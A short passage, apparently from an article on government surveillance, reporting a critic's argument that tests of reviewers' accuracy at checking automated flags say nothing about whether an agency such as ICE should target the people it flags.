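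Green also warns that better review could make an unjust system easier to defend. The tests measure whether reviewers can tell a correct flag from a wrong one, but not whether the agency should be looking for the kind of people it flags. An ICE analyst could pass all 300 tests and then correctly confirm that a student had co-written an article in her university newspaper.
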